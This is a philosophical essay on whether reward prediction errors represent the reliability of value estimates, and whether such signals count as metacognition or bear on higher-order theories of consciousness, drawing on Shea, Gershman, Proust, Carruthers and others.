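### Looking for errors

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a different use for prediction errors. His theoretical agent chooses its own goals, preferring those it expects to bring positive errors. The expected prediction error is the average discounted sum of errors from the current state onwards. As noted earlier, this equals the value error as long as the estimates stay fixed.

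| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| New maze | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Overrated maze | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The agent chooses the new maze, although the familiar one has a higher true value. Once its estimate for the new maze reaches 0.6, it stops pursuing it and looks for another goal. An agent that sought large errors of either sign would have no preference between the new and overrated mazes. Gershman also describes a version that gives some weight to value itself, so that an agent with perfect estimates would still prefer better outcomes.

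Noise raises associability, but it doesn't raise the expected prediction error, because errors due to good and bad luck cancel out on average. The expected prediction error is therefore a much better candidate for representing accuracy.

The agent doesn't know the true value, so it can't calculate its error directly. It has to predict the error, for example by storing an average of past errors for each action, as one algorithm that Gershman discusses does. This stored prediction can go out of date. Suppose a lever gives six drops on average, the agent's estimate is 2, and it has learned to expect an error of +4. Something then corrects the estimate to 6 without changing the stored +4. The +4 is still true if it means "the lever gives four drops more than *two drops*", but it is now false if it means "the estimate is 4 too low". The second reading explains why the agent wastes time on a lever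 it can learn nothing more from.

The two readings give the same result for every error in the simpler learner, but different results in this case. A defender of the amount reading could say that the amount is now six, because the agent currently expects six. But then whether the stored prediction is correct depends on what the estimate represents, as Shea's test requires.

The evidence that brains use such a quantity is indirect. Gershman cites findings that people avoid information when they have a hint that it will be bad, and that pigeons will accept half as much food in exchange for a light that shows whether food is coming. He attributes the avoidance to estimates that are too high and the pigeons' choice to estimates that are too low. Without an independent measure of those estimates, his theory can fit either result. He also notes that researchers have yet to test whether the theory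 predicts which goals people choose, or whether dopamine helps cause that choice.

### Does the original error have this content?

A learning system can use its prediction errors to judge how reliable its estimates are, even if no single error represents reliability. A shop manager who counts the till every evening might conclude after a month of shortfalls that a clerk is careless, but a £3 shortfall on one evening concerns only that day's cash and sales record. Similarly, a learner needs each error to give the correct difference between the estimate and the target. The average or variance of the errors, or a prediction of future errors, might instead represent how accurate the estimate is.

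Using prediction errors to judge reliability strengthens the case for Shea's more modest claim that the error represents a mismatch. A mechanism that discards the error's sign can't be following an instruction to raise or lower the estimate, so if the same signal also reaches that mechanism, the signal is probably more than an instruction. Pooling errors from trials with different estimates is another reason to describe them all as differences from what the learner expected.

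Gershman's 2017 paper suggests that an estimate's reliability affects the dopamine signal itself, because dopamine neurons signal the error divided by the squared error the learner should expect. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 4, an error of 10 becomes 10/(4 + 4) = 1.25 for an estimate with a variance of 4, and 10/(1 + 4) = 2 for one with a variance of 1. Multiplying each result by the estimate's variance gives the same corrections as before, 5 and 2. The proposal is meant to explain recordings in which dopamine neurons responded about equally to rewards of very different sizes, when each reward followed its own cue half the time.

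If this is right, the signal represents how large an error is relative to what the learner should expect. It still doesn't represent the estimate's reliability, because a scaled error of 2 could also come from an error of 16 and an expected squared error of 8. Noise and the estimate's variance both affect the scaling, and the signal doesn't distinguish between them.

None of these experiments establishes that the brain calculates reliability from the same signal that corrects its value estimates. Li and colleagues found associability and signed errors in different regions, and the amygdala might independently calculate how surprising an outcome is. An experimenter could test this by artificially raising dopamine firing on some rewarded trials and lowering it on others, so that the animal's estimate stays about the same on average but its errors are larger. If the animal then learned faster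 when the reward really changed, its brain would be using the dopamine error to decide how much to trust the estimate. Otherwise, the brain probably gets that information from another signal.

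## Would such content amount to metacognition, and does it matter for consciousness?

Psychologists often describe metacognition as thinking about thinking, but metacognition and metarepresentation can occur separately. For example, someone may feel sure of an answer because it came to mind quickly. Speed is a feature of the remembering, not of what the memory represents, so a signal that tracked only speed would not pass Shea's test. A prediction error, on the other hand, might pass the test without doing what some researchers require of metacognition.

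### Automatic and shareable metacognition

Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, define metacognition as control that uses representations of a cognitive process's properties. In their example, the average firing rate of some neurons in visual cortex represents the length of a line. The amount of disagreement among these neurons carries information about how reliable that representation is. If the brain uses this information to decide how much weight to give the perception, it has a metacognitive representation, whereas disagreement that nothing uses only correlates with reliability.

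Shea and colleagues distinguish two systems of metacognition. System 1 is automatic, need not be conscious, and coordinates processes within one individual. They think it is common among animals. System 2 relies on working memory and lets people say how sure they are. It is probably unique to humans, and they suggest that its purpose is to help people act together. A person's brain can learn how reliable its own signals are, but it has no direct access to anyone else's, so people have to tell each other how confident they are. They cite experiments in which pairs of people made more accurate judgments about what they had seen if they could discuss their confidence.

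Prediction errors belong to system 1 in this scheme. Shea and colleagues call them a central source of metacognitive representations and, citing Shea's original paper, say that an error can represent the *reliability* of a value estimate. This is stronger than the original thesis that the error represents a mismatch between the estimate and the feedback. The original thesis is safer because a reliable estimate can still be followed by an unlucky payoff. A mismatch is still a property of the estimate, so the error could still count as metacognitive. However, Shea and colleagues also define cognitive control as guiding thought and behaviour by current goals and intentions, and an automatic correction to a stored number fits that definition poorly.

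Errors may also contribute to explicit metacognition. Shea and colleagues suggest that large errors can make a perception or action feel difficult, and that people can learn what this feeling means and tell others about it. Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive feelings*, propose a more elaborate link, in which bodily changes are cues for predicting how the errors in a mental process will develop. On either account, the feeling is metacognitive, but it doesn't follow that each error contributing to it is metacognitive too.

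### Monitoring without metarepresentation

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defines metacognition differently, as the ability to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity, such as trying to remember something. She argues that animals and infants can do this without metarepresentation, but she sets a higher standard for metarepresentation than Shea does, because she thinks it requires concepts, including a concept of oneself. So her view that a monkey can be metacognitive without metarepresenting is compatible with Shea's view that the monkey's brain contains non-conceptual metarepresentations.

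Some of Proust's evidence comes from infants of 12 and 18 months. They watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes and, after a delay, pointed to the box they wanted to search. The toy was in a pocket they couldn't reach, so the experimenters could measure how long they kept looking. Their persistence depended on whether they had pointed to the right box as well as on the length of the delay. If it reflected only the strength of the memory, it should have depended only on the delay. She concludes that infants are sensitive to their own uncertainty long before they can report it.

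Proust distinguishes learning from external feedback, such as juice, from learning from the cognitive activity itself, such as how easily an answer comes. The second kind has its own error signal, the *confidence prediction error*, which is the difference between the learner's present confidence and the confidence it expects based on past trials. If a monkey expects to be 60% confident on a task but is 90% confident of its answer, the error is +0.3, and it arises before any reward. She cites evidence that this signal involves the ventral striatum and the ventral tegmental area, which also feature in the reward experiments.

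The reward prediction error and the confidence error have the same form, but in Proust's scheme only the confidence error clearly belongs to metacognition. Learning how much juice a lever gives is not monitoring one's own cognitive activity, even if the learning signal represents an estimate. The confidence error would belong to metacognition even if it had no metarepresentational content.

### Executive control, effort and curiosity

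In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers argues that researchers use "metacognition" for two different things. One is executive control, in which some processes monitor and direct others, and the other is metarepresentation of one's own mind. Suppose a monkey can choose whether to take a memory test. It could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is what it remembers seeing. Following the rule takes executive control, but the rule is about the screen, not the monkey's memory.

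Carruthers predicted that people who find it hard to represent mental states, including some autistic people, would still skip difficult trials sensibly but would judge their own certainty less accurately. Carruthers and Williams report an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues in which autistic adults did as well as others on a skipping task like those used with monkeys, but worse on explicit judgements of confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. Carruthers and Williams conclude that the skipping task does not involve metacognition. They acknowledge that people might instead have two separate metacognitive capacities, which is close to what Shea and colleagues propose.

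The comment on the two concepts does not discuss prediction errors. If Shea is right, though, a prediction error would be metarepresentation without executive control, because it changes the value estimate automatically. The monkey's rule is an example of the reverse, executive control without metarepresentation.

In later work, Carruthers and Williams separate model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simple model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents a mental state or process without such a model. (These terms have different meanings in reinforcement learning, where a learner that plans with a detailed model of a maze is model-based even if its only metacognition is model-free.) They think animals probably do have some model-free metacognition, and defend two cases.

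The first is mental effort. Many animals can decide whether a task is worth concentrating on, and Carruthers and Williams argue that this decision depends on a signal that represents how heavily the animal is using its attention and working memory. Like a fuel gauge, the signal goes up and down with the quantity it represents. It is hard to reinterpret as a signal about the task, because the same task can take more effort from an animal that is tired. But it represents how hard a process is working and not what any state represents, so it would not pass Shea's test. (That doesn't show that it is not a metarepresentation, since Shea offers the test only as a sufficient condition.)

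The second is curiosity, which Carruthers and Williams treated in 2019 as a first-order attitude to a question, such as what is in a box. They later held that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content *unknown*. Whether the box's contents are unknown depends on what the animal knows as well as on the box.

A prediction error would fit the model-free category well because it requires no model of the mind. If Carruthers and Williams accepted Shea's reading, they would therefore have little reason to exclude prediction errors. They could still prefer their own cases, since "two drops fewer than eight" is a plausible first-order content for an error of −2, and the effort signal seems to have no first-order content that simple.

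### Judging one's own decision

Confidence judgements are a more familiar kind of metacognition. Comstock (2019) notes that a person who is worse than someone else at telling two pictures apart may be better at judging which of her own answers are right. In *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung review brain-imaging studies that separate the two abilities.

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed an influential model of how people judge their own answers in 2017. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the simplest models, one noisy sample of evidence determines both the answer and the confidence. A person who always gives the likelier answer could then never think she had probably got it wrong. But people often notice their mistakes immediately, without being told. Fleming and Daw explain this by proposing that confidence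 comes from a separate inference, which has its own sample of evidence and takes the person's answer into account.

Suppose both directions are equally likely, and the mechanism that chooses the answer is right 80% of the time. The answer "right" is then evidence in itself, favouring rightward motion by 4 to 1. If the second sample has independent noise and favours leftward motion by 6 to 1, the overall odds are 4 to 6, so the person is only 40% confident in her answer. If the second sample favours rightward motion by 6 to 1, the odds are 24 to 1 and she is 96% confident. (The full model also allows the two samples to share some of their noise, in which case the answer adds less evidence.)

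The calculation needs a figure for how accurate the person's own decisions are. If her answers were right only 60% of the time, the same conflicting sample would leave her 20% confident instead of 40%. Fleming and Daw point out that she could use the same calculation to judge someone else's answer. This makes the inference a simple case of what Carruthers and Williams call model-based metacognition.

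A learner can compute a reward prediction error only after it gets feedback, or a new estimate that stands in for feedback, whereas confidence can rise or fall before any feedback comes. The learner also doesn't need a measure of how accurate its estimates usually are, because it computes the error by subtracting one number from another.

Even so, confidence judgements can still be given a first-order reading. If the person answered "right", the probability that her answer was correct equals the probability that the dots were drifting right. The judgement looks metacognitive because she reached it by a calculation that treats her answer as the product of a fallible mechanism. The case for Shea's thesis likewise depends more on the learner's algorithm than on its behaviour.

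The same ambiguity affects research on animals. Proust describes an experiment in which rats judged which odour was stronger in a mixture. The reward for a correct choice came after several seconds, and the rats could give up waiting and start again. The activity of about 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the choice was correct. Rats chose correctly on some trials and wrongly on others with the same mixture, so the mixture's average reward could not explain this activity. But if a correct choice brings ten drops of water, being 80% confident is equivalent to expecting eight drops on that trial. The neurons might therefore represent the rat's chance of being right, or only how much water to expect. If they represent the expected water, they carry a value estimate that an ordinary prediction error could correct.

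### Being represented and being conscious

Shea says the contents of prediction errors are probably non-conscious. His thesis might still matter for consciousness, because some philosophers explain consciousness by metarepresentation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious because of a higher-order representation directed at it. They mainly try to explain why there is something it is like to be in some mental states, such as seeing red or being in pain.

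If a prediction error were a higher-order representation of the right kind, it would make the value estimate conscious. The error itself would be conscious only if some further state represented it. Higher-order theorists generally accept that the representation that makes a state conscious is usually unconscious. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) describe consciousness as "an unconscious re-description process" in the subtitle of *Higher order thoughts in action*.

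But higher-order theories don't say that just any representation of a state makes it conscious.

#### What the higher-order state has to represent

David Rosenthal, a prominent defender of the approach, holds that a state is conscious when the creature has a suitable thought that it is in that state. For the rat, this would be a thought like "I am expecting eight drops". On his view, what it is like to be in a conscious state depends on how the higher-order thought represents that state.

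The prediction error falls well short of this. An error of −2 represents the estimate as 2 too high without representing what the estimate is. If the error determined what it was like for the rat to have an expectation, expecting eight drops would feel the same as expecting three whenever the rat got two drops less juice than it expected. The error also doesn't represent the rat as having the estimate.

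The state that the error represents also poses a problem. Higher-order theories are meant to apply to perceptions, emotions and thoughts that a creature is currently having. A value estimate can stay in memory for weeks while the rat does other things, and a stored average doesn't obviously feel like anything, even when the rat uses it.

#### What form it has to take

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* distinguishes three main kinds of higher-order theory. Higher-order thought theory requires an actual thought about the mental state, and such thoughts are usually understood to involve concepts. Dispositional higher-order thought theory requires only that the state be available for such thoughts. Higher-order perception theory requires something like an inner sense that scans one's mental states, and it accommodates non-conceptual signals most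 easily.

Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, defends a stricter version, which requires higher-order thoughts with syntax, meaning that they combine symbols in a structured way. When a plan of several steps fails, a creature needs to work out which step was at fault, and Rolls thinks it does this by having thoughts about its earlier thoughts. TD learning also assigns credit or blame to earlier steps, but by passing numbers back from one estimate to the one before. A TD learner therefore solves a similar problem without meeting Rolls's condition.

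Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues' view comes closer to including prediction errors. In *Learning to be conscious*, they hold that consciousness requires at least being "sensitive to one's sensitivity". The prediction error might meet this requirement taken alone, because the estimate is sensitive to how much juice the lever gives, and the error is sensitive to the estimate. But they also think the brain has to learn to redescribe its own first-order states. In artificial versions of this idea, which Timmermans and colleagues discuss, one neural network performs a task and a second learns to judge how well the first is doing. The second network has to learn how the first network's states relate to its success. The subtraction that produces a prediction error doesn't involve learning anything about the estimate.

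#### Who can use it

The information must also be available to the whole creature, not just to one mechanism. Dopamine neurons broadcast their signal widely, but it may have only one effect in each place it reaches, such as adjusting the connections between neurons. Wide broadcast doesn't by itself make the information available for reasoning, planning or report.

Shea and Heyes (2009), in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, suggest a way to test whether an animal's memories are widely available. If an animal can use a memory of something it perceived to guide many different behaviours, they think this is good evidence that it is conscious. Experimenters could train an animal on one task that depends on judging its own memory, then see whether its success carries over to new tasks. A similar test could be applied to prediction errors. After the lever gives much less juice than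 a rat expected, the rat could be allowed to inspect the lever or bet on the next payoff. If it used these opportunities well without separate training, that would suggest information about the mismatch was available for more than correcting an estimate. But the rat might only be responding to its lowered estimate or its uncertainty about the lever, so the experimenters would need to hold both constant.

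### The objection from simple learners

If any metarepresentation that passed Shea's test were enough for consciousness, a program with two stored numbers and a rule for correcting them would be conscious of its estimates, provided that it calculated the error separately. A program that used the averaging form of the rule would make the same choices without being conscious of anything. It is hard to believe that consciousness could depend on such a small difference in arithmetic.

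Higher-order theorists faced similar cases before Shea's paper. The philosopher Georges Rey objected that ordinary computers already monitor their own internal states. William Lycan, who defends higher-order perception theory, replied that a monitor counts only if it supplies information for the whole subject to use. He also thinks that consciousness comes in degrees, so a system with very little self-monitoring might be only very slightly conscious.

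The first reply seems to me a better defence against the two-number program than the second, though the program is so simple that its update rule is nearly the whole subject.

The reply is stronger for a rat, because a rat has perception, memory and many kinds of behaviour that could use a monitor's output, but its prediction errors may affect these only by changing what the rat expects.

Requiring concepts or syntax would exclude the program more decisively, but it would also exclude the rat and probably human infants. Many people find that as hard to accept as a conscious program. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering expresses doubt that such requirements mark a real boundary, and suggests that neuroscience may eventually replace the distinction between higher-order perceptions and higher-order thoughts with something more precise.

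In a talk listed on the seminar site World Wide, the speaker argues that recent work has blurred the distinction between first-order and higher-order theories. One example is Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring, on which a higher-order state only has to tag a perception with a time and mark it as reliable, without representing its content again. This weakens the objection that an error of −2 leaves out what the estimate is, since Lau's tag also leaves out what the perception shows. But the error marks an estimate of reward as differing from the feedback, whereas the tag marks a perception as a trustworthy guide to the world at present. A signal for the reliability of a perception, like the one Shea and colleagues describe in visual cortex, would be much closer to Lau's tag.

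The objection to higher-order theories would apply even if prediction errors represented only rewards such as juice, and not the accuracy of earlier value estimates. A simple machine could have a gauge of how hard its processor was working, much like the effort signal that Carruthers and Williams describe, and higher-order theorists would still have to explain why that gauge did not make the machine conscious.
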